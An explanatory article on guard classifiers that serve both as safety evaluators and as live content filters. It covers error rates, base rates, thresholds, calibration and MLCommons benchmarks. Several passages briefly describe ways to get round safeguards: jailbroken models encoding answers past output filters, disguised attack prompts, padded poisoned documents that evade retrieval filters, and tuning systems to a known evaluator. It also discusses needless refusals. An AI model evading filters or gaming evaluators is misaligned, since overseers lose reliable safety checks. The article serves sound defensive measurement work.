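# Guard classifiers as both safety evaluators and policy enforcers: why one model is used for both jobs, and what can go wrong

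## What a guard classifier is and the two jobs it is given

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that reads a prompt sent to an AI system, the system's response, or both, and labels the text safe or unsafe under a policy. The policy defines what counts as unsafe. It may be a written list of rules or a pattern the guard has learned from labelled examples. Most current guards are language models trained further for this single task, and they are usually much smaller than the models whose text they check.

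Guards have two main uses. In the evaluator role, a tester collects a system's responses and uses the guard's verdicts to estimate how often the system produces unsafe content. In the enforcer role, the guard runs while people use the system, and software blocks, replaces or reroutes whatever it flags. One guard often serves in both roles, sometimes for the same system. Its mistakes then affect both the system's users and the estimates of how safe the system is.

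### From policy to label

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard that Meta built by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a general language model. The training data was three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts with responses, which Meta's red team (staff who probe models for bad behaviour) had labelled by hand. The table shows the four parts of each call to the guard, using an example from the paper, with the guard's output in the last row.

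| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the agent's messages for unsafe content |
| Policy | O1 Violence and Hate; O2 Sexual Content; O3 Criminal Planning, with notes on what the agent may and may not do |
| Conversation | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent's advice is to go to the zoo and steal one |
| Output format | First line "safe" or "unsafe"; if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories |
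| **Output** | unsafe<br>O3 |

If the task line specifies the user's messages instead, the correct output is "safe", because a question about buying a tiger breaks none of the three rules. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines the two tasks generally as classifying whether the request is unsafe (prompt moderation) and whether the response is unsafe given the prompt (response moderation). The later Llama Guard 4 uses the same format with fourteen categories. In an example on NVIDIA's page for that model, a question about how to make a bomb produces "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons.

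Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can replace it without retraining the guard. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories in its input. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional safety classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. However, OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

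Behind the one-word verdict there is usually a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Inan and colleagues read the guard's score off the probability of the first token in its output. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard from the French company Mistral, gives an exact formula. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. The model computes a raw value z for each of the two answers, and the score is

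s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 1 and z_no is 2, then s is about 0.27. The guard labels an item unsafe when its score is above a threshold. Mistral sets the threshold at 0.5, so this item passes. If an operator lowered it to 0.2, the same model would label the same text unsafe.

Some guards offer this choice through their labels. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or application. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a strict mode that counts controversial items as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe. To label the training data, the team compared stricter and looser versions of the guard and marked items as controversial when the versions disagreed.

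### Refusals, judges and reward models

A guard is separate from the model it checks. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, which changes its weights (the numbers it has learned). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) classes this refusal training as a model-level defence and filters as system-level defences. Developers combine the two because the guard may still work when the main model falls to a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to defeat refusal training. However, *HarmBench* notes that a jailbroken model can help its user get past an output filter by encoding its answer.

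Researchers also prompt general-purpose models to grade responses, and they call a model used this way an LLM judge. A guard, by contrast, is trained specifically for the task and has a narrow set of outputs. That training matters for small models. When Inan and colleagues gave the guard's task to the original Llama 2 7B, it produced only malformed text, without either of the two labels. The distinction between guards and judges is less clear with larger models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can read any policy and reasons at length before its verdict, much as a judge does, but OpenAI fine-tuned it for classification.

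A reward model also scores responses, but developers use its scores during training to push the main model towards higher-scoring answers. Those scores usually reflect which answers people prefer, with no policy and no fixed line between safe and unsafe. Developers can also use a guard's scores this way, as the Qwen team did with Qwen3Guard.

### The evaluator role

HarmBench, a widely used set of 510 harmful behaviours for testing language models, shows the evaluator role in a standard form. An attack method first turns each behaviour into test prompts. The system under test then answers them, and a classifier labels each answer 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The result is the attack success rate: the share of harmful test requests for which a judge, here the classifier, finds that the system gave an unsafe response. For a behaviour y and N test prompts x₁ to x_N, Mazeika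 and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to prompt xᵢ and c is the classifier. Everything the formula takes in about safety comes through c.

The developers of c choose its criterion. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the result is a malicious script that would not run, because they wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence. Llama Guard instead classifies text by whether it breaks the listed rules.

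Published red-teaming research often uses classifiers to judge harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and 39 used a named classifier to judge harm, most often Llama Guard. LLM judges appeared in 35, with some overlap between the two groups, and only 13 used human annotation. Just five papers developed their own definition of harm. Most of the others took theirs from the dataset, the classifier or the judge's prompt.

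### The enforcer role

An input filter checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the response before the user sees it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard that only filters inputs and sits in front of other safeguards. According to the page for Llama Guard 4, an input filter catches unsafe content early, whereas an output filter gives the main model a chance to answer an unsafe prompt safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

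The prompt alone can be a poor predictor of whether an interaction will be unsafe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested several guards with and without the response. Given only the prompt, Llama Guard 3 caught 73% of the unsafe interactions, but only about 5% of its flags were correct. This is a hard test for a guard built to judge requests, because a harmful request often gets a harmless answer.

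Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it, so an operator whose output filter needs the complete text must either hold the answer back or risk showing part of it before the check. A token-by-token, or streaming, filter works during generation. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version with an added classification layer that checks each new token, so that software can stop an answer midway. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares such filters by counting a response as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time, so one false alarm is enough for a long, harmless answer to be counted as unsafe.

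Speed and computing requirements limit which guard an operator can use on live traffic. SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source family of guards for AI agents, has a slow mode that writes out an analysis for auditors and a fast mode for live requests. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports a delay of 45 to 57 milliseconds per item in fast mode. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. This kind of safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

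### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A guard's verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and an experiment by Wan and colleagues provides real counts of each. They attacked two Llama models with GCG, an automated method that searches for text that makes a model comply, and collected 1,040 responses. One researcher labelled every response by hand, and Llama Guard 3 labelled them too.

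| | Unsafe (human label) | Safe (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard: unsafe** | 45 true positives | 20 false positives | 65 |
| **Guard: safe** | 3 false negatives | 972 true negatives | 975 |
| **Total** | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

"Positive" always means "judged unsafe". A false positive is a safe item that the guard calls unsafe, and a false negative is an unsafe item that the guard calls safe. Three rates follow from the table:

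- Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly unsafe items that the guard flags: 45 of 48, or 94%.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe items that the guard passes: 972 of 992, or 98%. The false positive rate is the remaining 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly unsafe: 45 of 65, or 69%.

Precision is so much lower than the other two because safe responses vastly outnumber unsafe ones here, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. The attack success rate also changes, from 4.6% by the human labels to 6.3% (65 of 1,040) by the guard's count. These figures don't measure how well Llama Guard 3 performs in general, because one person's judgments served as the ground truth and the prompt that Wan and colleagues gave the guard left out its official list of hazard categories. Meta's in-house tests of Llama Guard 4 as an output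 filter found a sensitivity of only 41% to 69% across four kinds of material, with false positive rates between 3% and 11%.

Developers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only when both are high. F1 depends on how readily the guard flags content and on whose labels count as correct. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another collection of prompts, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

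### A short history

Automated moderation of this kind is older than chatbots. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service that scores short texts for "toxicity" between 0 and 1. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers also used it to measure toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Many researchers chose their own threshold for labeling a text toxic, such as 0.7, and often did not report it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

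OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service, returned a score and a label for each of eleven categories in 2023 and now covers thirteen. Inan and colleagues thought such tools were a poor fit for chatbots because they enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish a user's request from an AI system's answer. Their Llama Guard, released in December 2023, used one model to classify both requests and answers. It beat OpenAI's service and Perspective by a wide margin on Meta's own test set, which matched Llama Guard's policy. On OpenAI's test set, which matched OpenAI's policy, Llama Guard scored slightly below OpenAI's service when given OpenAI's categories in its prompt but no examples.

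Two classifiers from 2024 added new tasks. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues built a classifier specifically for evaluation, fine-tuning Llama 2 13B to decide whether an attack had succeeded. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a single open model that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals, so a tester can also count how often a system declines to answer. In September 2025, Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages and dialects, and OpenAI followed in October with gpt-oss-safeguard.

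Guards released in 2026 have mostly continued the shift towards policies that the operator writes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), dated June, describes a guard that labels a prompt and its response together and accepts a custom policy. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) followed in August with a guard small enough to run on one 16-gigabyte graphics card. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports Mistral's own comparison on text benchmarks, in which Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard tie at an F1 of 84.9, followed by Qwen3Guard at 84.0, Nemotron 3.5 at 83.3 and Llama Guard 4 at 69.1. Meta left competitors out of its published results for Llama Guard 4 because other guards typically follow different policies, a problem that also affects Mistral's ranking.

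## Why one model can do both jobs

Any model that labels responses as safe or unsafe can both score a test and run a filter. The argument for using one guard in both roles has four premises:

1. Both jobs need the same function, which takes a text and a policy and returns a verdict.
2. A test should measure the policy that the operator will enforce.
3. Expert labels are costly, so one trained model should serve both jobs.
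4. If the test and the filter share their verdicts, test results predict live behaviour.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The strong claim is that the operator should use the same weights, policy and threshold in both roles. The weak claim is that the same weights can serve in both roles, while the operator chooses the policy and threshold separately for each.

Developers often intend their guards for both jobs. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-safeguard lists input and output filtering, online content labelling and offline labelling among its uses. *WildGuard* presents its model as a single tool for moderation and evaluation, and reports that the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4% when the model was used as a filter in a chat interface. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) lists offline benchmarking, automated red-teaming and live guardrails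 as uses of the same safety judges. The content-safety test in NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* requires the company's own guard as its judge. Inan and colleagues presented Llama Guard as a safeguard for conversations between people and AI systems, and testers only later adopted it as a judge.

### The same function

A guard g takes a policy p and a text x and returns g(p, x), which is 1 if the text is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Evaluators and enforcers use the same calculation. An evaluator averages the value over many test responses, and an enforcer blocks a response whenever the value is 1.

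However, testers often also need to know whether the system refused. *WildGuard* gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer is harmless, and so is a refusal from a model that mistakes the question for a violent one. A guard that only detects harm labels both "safe", so a test based on it would miss the needless refusal. To measure the problem, *WildGuard* tested guards without a refusal label by counting "safe" as a refusal and "unsafe" as compliance. Llama Guard 2 scored an F1 of only 64.1 at detecting refusals, below the 71.0 of a simple search for typical refusal phrases, although it scored 90.8 at detecting harmful responses. The WildGuard model, which has a separate refusal label, scored 92.8 at detecting refusals. A live filter can ignore that label, so testers don't need a second model to get it. *WildGuard* also reports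 that training one model on all three tasks worked better than training separate models.

A harder problem is that testers can give a guard information that it would lack in live use. The classifier in HarmBench's formula receives the behaviour y that the attacker wanted to elicit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, in which the evaluator uses the original harmful request as context when an attack disguises it. A live filter has only the disguised version. The same model can still do both jobs, but it may be less accurate as a filter than it was in the test.

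### Testing the enforced policy

Testing a system against one policy cannot show whether it complies with another. For example, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* includes a policy on dangerous online challenges for chatbots used by teenagers. Under this policy, a chatbot may explain why taking too much of an allergy drug is dangerous but may not encourage anyone to try it. A general test for violence and crime could easily lack such a rule. OpenAI offers its teen policies for both real-time filtering and offline analysis, so a developer can count violations of the same rules that the filter applies.

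The main objection is that the enforced policy may be inadequate. If it doesn't cover medical advice, a test under it will show no medical-advice violations, however bad the system's advice is. Buyers and regulators also need a common policy to compare systems whose operators enforce different rules. An operator can meet both needs by running a second test under a broader or public standard. This takes little extra work with a guard that accepts any policy, but it departs from the strong claim because the second test applies rules that the filter does not. An operator can also test against the enforced policy without using the enforcing model, for example by having people apply the policy to a sample of responses.

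### The cost of labels

Human judgment would be ideal for both testing and live filtering, but Eiras and colleagues consider it infeasible at the scale needed. Training data is also expensive to label by hand. The *WildGuard* team used GPT-4 to label much of theirs and had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but on only 82% for harmful responses. Using one model for both jobs spreads the cost of labeling and checking across them.

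But a developer can also train two models on one set of labels. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on MLCommons' general safety benchmark, argues that training an evaluator purely for a benchmark is easy because the task is narrow and the developers know all the prompts in advance, but that this narrowness makes the evaluator much less useful elsewhere. The shortage of labels is therefore a better reason to share training data than to use one model for both jobs.

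The argument that one model saves work and money is more convincing for an operator that downloads an open guard and trains nothing. With a second guard, that operator would have to tune another threshold, update another model and run more hardware. Labels matter less to such an operator, especially if the guard can apply a written policy.

### Predicting live behaviour

If the same guard runs with the same settings in testing and in deployment, and the test material resembles live traffic, the share of items flagged in the test is an estimate of the share the filter will block. This is true even when the guard is often wrong, because it makes the same kinds of mistakes in both places.

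*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes how Uber runs its guard in "shadow mode", where it labels live traffic for an AI agent but blocks nothing. The team finds legitimate requests that the guard's rules do not cover and adds them to the list of permitted requests. OpenAI similarly recommends running a new policy through gpt-oss-safeguard before rollout to see how the model would label content.

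These trials predict what the filter will do, not how much harm will reach users. If a guard does not recognise a coded insult, it will pass the insult both in the test and in live use. The test correctly predicts that the filter won't block the insult, but users still receive it. Test material can also differ from live traffic in ways that change the guard's accuracy. Eiras and colleagues found that rewriting responses as stories raised some judges' error rates. Shadow mode largely avoids this mismatch because it uses real traffic. To estimate the harm that the guard misses, the operator needs labels from another source, such as people who review a sample of the items it passed.

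### Which premises support which claim

The table shows how far each premise supports sharing the weights, the policy and the threshold.

| Premise | Same weights | Same policy | Same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs need the same function | Makes it possible | No bearing | No bearing |
| The test should measure the enforced policy | No bearing | Requires it | No bearing |
| Labels are costly | Favours it | No bearing | No bearing |
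| Shared verdicts predict live behaviour | Requires it | Requires it | Requires it |

Only the premise about prediction supports the whole strong claim, and only when the purpose is to forecast what the filter will block. The weak claim needs only the premises about the function and the cost of labels.

One set of weights is easy to use with two thresholds because a guard's score does not depend on the threshold. A tester who keeps the scores can use a single run to calculate both the share that the filter would block and an estimate of the unsafe share at whichever threshold best matches human labels.

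### Policies supplied at run time

gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy with every call. If the test and the filter take their policy from the same file, an operator can edit that file and change both at once. The new results will not be comparable with the old ones, however, unless the tester also runs the stored responses through the guard again under the new wording.

OpenAI's guide contrasts this design with guards it calls "prebaked", such as Llama Guard, which have built-in definitions of unsafe content. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers they can use the Llama Guard 2 prompt as a template for their own categories.

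A shared policy also means one drafting mistake affects both jobs. OpenAI's teen policy on dangerous activities has a section on allowed content, which includes advice to contact poison control after an overdose. Suppose an operator adapts the policy and leaves that section out. The guard might then flag the advice, and if it did, the filter would block it and the test would count it as a violation. To the operator, it would look as though the chatbot produces dangerous content and the filter catches it. If the operator instead forgot to forbid something, the filter would let it through and the test would report no problem. Two separately written policies would disagree at least sometimes, which would give the operator a reason to investigate.

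OpenAI's drafting advice suggests how much the wording matters. OpenAI recommends clear definitions, criteria for both violating and safe content, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It also recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and stating which rule takes priority when rules conflict. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens reasonably well.

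Putting several policies in one prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy, according to the same guide. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test with several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave the correct label under every policy for 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was fine-tuned from. This measure is strict, since a guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right for only 48% of items.

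Policies can also become outdated. Pal and colleagues note that developers often change an agent's prompts, tools and data sources, and must then update the description of what the agent may do. At Uber, a language model analyses the agent's code to draft a list of permitted kinds of request. The team adds a list of forbidden kinds and resolves any overlaps, because a request that fits both lists gives the guard conflicting evidence. On the team's own benchmark, this guard approved 4.7% of the items it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a generic guard based on a language model. If a test used the same outdated lists as the guard, it would count the guard's outdated decisions as correct.

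### MLCommons and Llama Guard

MLCommons first used a public filter to judge responses and later moved to a private evaluator. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 chat models on 43,090 prompts in seven hazard categories. It used the first Llama Guard, which it described as a safety filter, to judge the 560,170 responses. The team chose Llama Guard partly because its weights were open and they could examine its design. They had also considered Perspective API, but it performed poorly on some types of content, had biases across social groups and was mostly used to measure toxicity alone.

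Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of the responses as unsafe. To check it, three trained annotators labelled 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, only 358 of the flagged responses (54%) were unsafe, as were 88 of the unflagged ones (13%). If both shares held for the full set, about 15% of all responses would have been unsafe, roughly three times the share Llama Guard flagged, because most responses were unflagged. Its accuracy would have been about 85%, almost the same as labelling every response safe. These estimates are rough because the team spread the sample across models and hazards instead of drawing it at random.

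Vidgen and colleagues considered Llama Guard accurate enough for this early version of the benchmark, but they warned readers not to treat the grades as meaningful signals about safety. The benchmark graded each system relative to a reference model. As a precaution against a conflict of interest, the team excluded any model that Meta had used to build Llama Guard from that role.

Meta, in turn, adopted the benchmark's categories. Featherless AI's *meta-llama/Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B* (2024), a hosting company's page for Llama Guard 2, dates the model to April 2024, the month of the v0.5 paper, and lists 11 harm categories aligned with the MLCommons taxonomy. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* and NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, pages for the third and fourth versions, also base the guard's categories on that taxonomy. Shared categories make it easier for an operator to test and filter under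 the same headings, but they don't guarantee the same verdicts, because two guards that both have a hate category can still differ in which sentences they assign to it.

The benchmark moved away from Llama Guard. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the v0.5 team had identified risks that could give people a false sense of safety, and researchers and engineers worked on these problems for the next version, AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a single off-the-shelf evaluator could introduce bias, especially if it scored its own developer's systems more favourably. AILuminate therefore combines the verdicts of several models. Some are open evaluator models trained further for the benchmark, and others are general language models with special prompts. The team considered Llama Guard, WildGuard and two other guards as starting points.

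MLCommons keeps secret which models are in its evaluator ensemble and how it combines them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who could use the ensemble as a guard could get a perfect score for a system that was less than perfectly safe. This directly contradicts the strong claim for public benchmarks. But the team still built its evaluator partly from the same kinds of model that operators use as filters, so the weak claim holds if it allows for extra training as well as different settings.

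MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide to its safety benchmark, describes two practice versions that still use open evaluators such as Llama Guard: a demo with 1,200 prompts and an offline test with 12,000. Developers can run them repeatedly while they adjust a system. The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts and the private evaluator, which MLCommons still describes as a tuned ensemble. Only results from the official test may appear under the MLCommons name. A developer that also uses Llama Guard as its live filter may therefore have the same model in both roles during practice, but not in the official test.

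The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues separates the policy from the model even more clearly. Its evaluator checks whether the system refused, decodes any disguised text and then gives two scores from 0 to 2 instead of a single verdict. One measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much practical help it provides. A separate set of rules converts the scores into a violation or a pass, and in most categories a 2 on either scale is a violation. MLCommons can change those rules without rewriting the scoring instructions.

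The scoring instructions and violation rules are public, so an operator can enforce the same policy with its own guard. The evaluator's component models and prompts are kept private so that developers can't tune their systems to satisfy the evaluator instead of meeting the standard. Maple and colleagues also excluded the component models from the systems they tested. Even with this separation, the evaluator was inaccurate, passing 16.4% of violating responses and flagging 37.9% of acceptable ones.

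## How the two jobs ask different things of the same verdict

A tester who knows that MLCommons' jailbreak evaluator wrongly flags 37.9% of acceptable responses can allow for this when estimating how often a system fails. An operator who used the same model as a filter would block that share of acceptable responses, and knowing the error rate would not help the users who lost those answers.

The table compares what each job requires.

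| | Evaluator | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of decision** | A rate over the whole test set | One prompt or response |
| **Cost of a false positive** | The system looks less safe than it is | A user loses a harmless answer |
| **Cost of a false negative** | The system looks safer than it is | Harmful content reaches a user |
| **Base rate** | Depends on the tester's prompts, often high | Depends on the users, usually very low |
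| **Time allowed** | Hours or days | Often well under a second |
| **Context visible** | The whole exchange, sometimes with the attacker's original request | The conversation so far, sometimes only the prompt |
| **Adaptation** | Limited if the evaluator stays private | Users notice a block and can try again |

### Single cases and rates

A guard's estimate of the share of unsafe responses can be nearly right even when many of its verdicts are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 test responses, half of them unsafe. It misses 50 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10 safe ones, so it flags 460 in total. Despite these 60 mistakes, its estimate of the unsafe share is 46%, only four points below the truth. In a live filter, the mistakes would not cancel out, and the guard would block 10 harmless responses and let 50 harmful ones reach users.

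A tester can still rank the systems correctly if the guard makes the same errors at the same rates on every system. The ranking becomes unreliable when the guard is more accurate on one system's responses than on another's.

For an enforcer, the product determines which error is worse. For social platforms, consumer chat and creative tools, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (June 2026) recommends guards that rarely block safe content. For clinical tools and child safety, it recommends guards that miss as little harmful content as possible, even if they block more safe content. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the guards in it, but says it carried out the analysis independently.

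### The base rate

The guard in the example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Suppose an operator uses it to filter a million live responses, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe.

| | Test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 500 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe and flagged | 450 | 900 |
| Safe but flagged | 10 | 19,980 |
| **Total flagged** | **460** | **20,880** |
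| **Precision** | **98%** | **4.3%** |
| Unsafe but passed | 50 | 100 |

Almost every flag is correct in the test, but in live traffic about 23 of every 24 flags are false alarms, and 100 unsafe responses still get through.

Nothing about the model has changed. Sensitivity depends only on the unsafe items and specificity only on the safe ones, so neither depends on the mix. Precision depends on both groups. If b is the base rate, then

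precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The test has one safe response for every unsafe one, while live traffic has 999. In live traffic, the 2% of safe responses that are wrongly flagged therefore far outnumber the 90% of unsafe responses that are correctly flagged. For half of the flags there to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

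A filter with low precision can still be usable. This one stops 90% of the unsafe responses and blocks 1 in 50 of the safe ones. The operator of a medical service might accept those rates, but the operator of a creative writing tool might not. If the operator sends flags to human reviewers instead of blocking automatically, it needs enough staff to review 20,880 flags.

The low base rate is also a problem for an evaluator who samples live traffic and relies on the raw count of flags. The guard flags 2.1% of the million responses, about 21 times the true unsafe share of 0.1%. The evaluator can correct for this if they know the guard's sensitivity and specificity.

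Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) give a similar example with real data in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts, most of which had a toxicity score from Perspective API, and varied the cutoff above which a scored text counted as unsafe. Qwen3Guard flagged the same texts each time, about 67% of the total. With the lowest cutoff, 90.6% of the texts counted as unsafe and Qwen3Guard's precision was 96.5%. With the highest, 24.5% counted as unsafe and its precision was 33.8%. Unlike in the invented example, the definition of "unsafe" changed along with the base rate, so sensitivity also changed, rising from 71% to 92%.

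A real guard's specificity often differs between the two settings, though the invented example also assumes it is the same. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 on three collections of ordinary questions about images and documents, which it assumed were entirely safe, and found false positive rates of 0.1%, 2.3% and 5.8%. On the example's 999,000 safe responses, the lowest rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and the highest about 58,000. An operator therefore needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

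### Ranking and thresholds

Researchers often summarise a guard's accuracy with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect guard has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update halved every score, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag anything. A live filter has to use one threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold is right.

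*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports an extreme case among filters meant to catch false documents that attackers plant in the collection a system searches to answer questions. The researchers padded planted medical documents with shuffled words until they were as long as the genuine ones. One filter, which they had built themselves, kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the planted documents at its deployed threshold. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%, so most of the failure came from the threshold. Of 21 published evaluations of such defences, 12 did not report a false positive rate at the threshold in use.

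An overall AUROC can also hide weaknesses against particular attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals. It found that for some attack families, a detector ranked the attacks well overall but caught few of them at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate.

Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated when developers update the main model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem in probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. A probe's operating point is its pair of true and false positive rates at the threshold in use. An update can move the false positive rate away from its target even if nobody changes the probe or its threshold. The paper measures this by dividing the actual rate by the target rate, so a result of 1 means the probe is still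 on target.

Default thresholds can be poor choices. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages and cultural settings, found that F1 for Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma peaked at a threshold of about 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. Changing the threshold had little effect on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model not trained as a guard, which tended to flag too much.

Choosing an enforcer's threshold usually needs to start with the highest acceptable false positive rate. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a security filter whose developers searched for the threshold settings that gave the highest F1 while keeping the false positive rate at or below 1%. They chose 1% because, above roughly that level, users report alert fatigue and begin to ignore or bypass a detector. In the million-response example, 1% would still mean 9,990 false alarms. The developers also calculated which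 threshold would give a 1% rate on each dataset. If those thresholds differ widely, a single setting will be too strict for some kinds of traffic and too lenient for others.

An evaluator can tolerate a higher false positive rate than a filter can, provided the tester knows both error rates on material like the test set. A guard known to have 80% sensitivity on such material may give a better estimate than one whose developer claims 95% on unrelated data. Most of the real traffic a filter handles is harmless, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for text meant to hijack a model, reports sensitivity at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

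These requirements can favour different models. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a model reason before its verdict improved overall accuracy but could reduce sensitivity at very low false positive rates. The same model might therefore be a better evaluator with reasoning and a better filter without it.

### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, tested this for nine open guards on 12 public datasets. They sorted each guard's verdicts into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

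ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of verdicts in group m, N is the total number of verdicts, acc is the share of verdicts in the group that are correct, and conf is the guard's average confidence in them. If a guard is 95% confident on average in a group but 75% of those verdicts are correct, the gap is 20 points. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group.

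The table shows each guard's average ECE, where lower is better. Three of the guards only classify responses.

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | – | 28.0% |
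| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | – | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% |

Liu and colleagues describe an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% as typically poor, and every average exceeds that. The main problem was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so even a guard with accurate labels can have unreliable confidence scores.

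Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Its F1 ranged from 44.4 on Llama 2's responses to 74.6 on Koala's. Some of these subsets may be small, and F1 also depends on how many unsafe responses each one contains. Still, with differences this large, it is risky to rank several systems with one guard without checking its errors on each.

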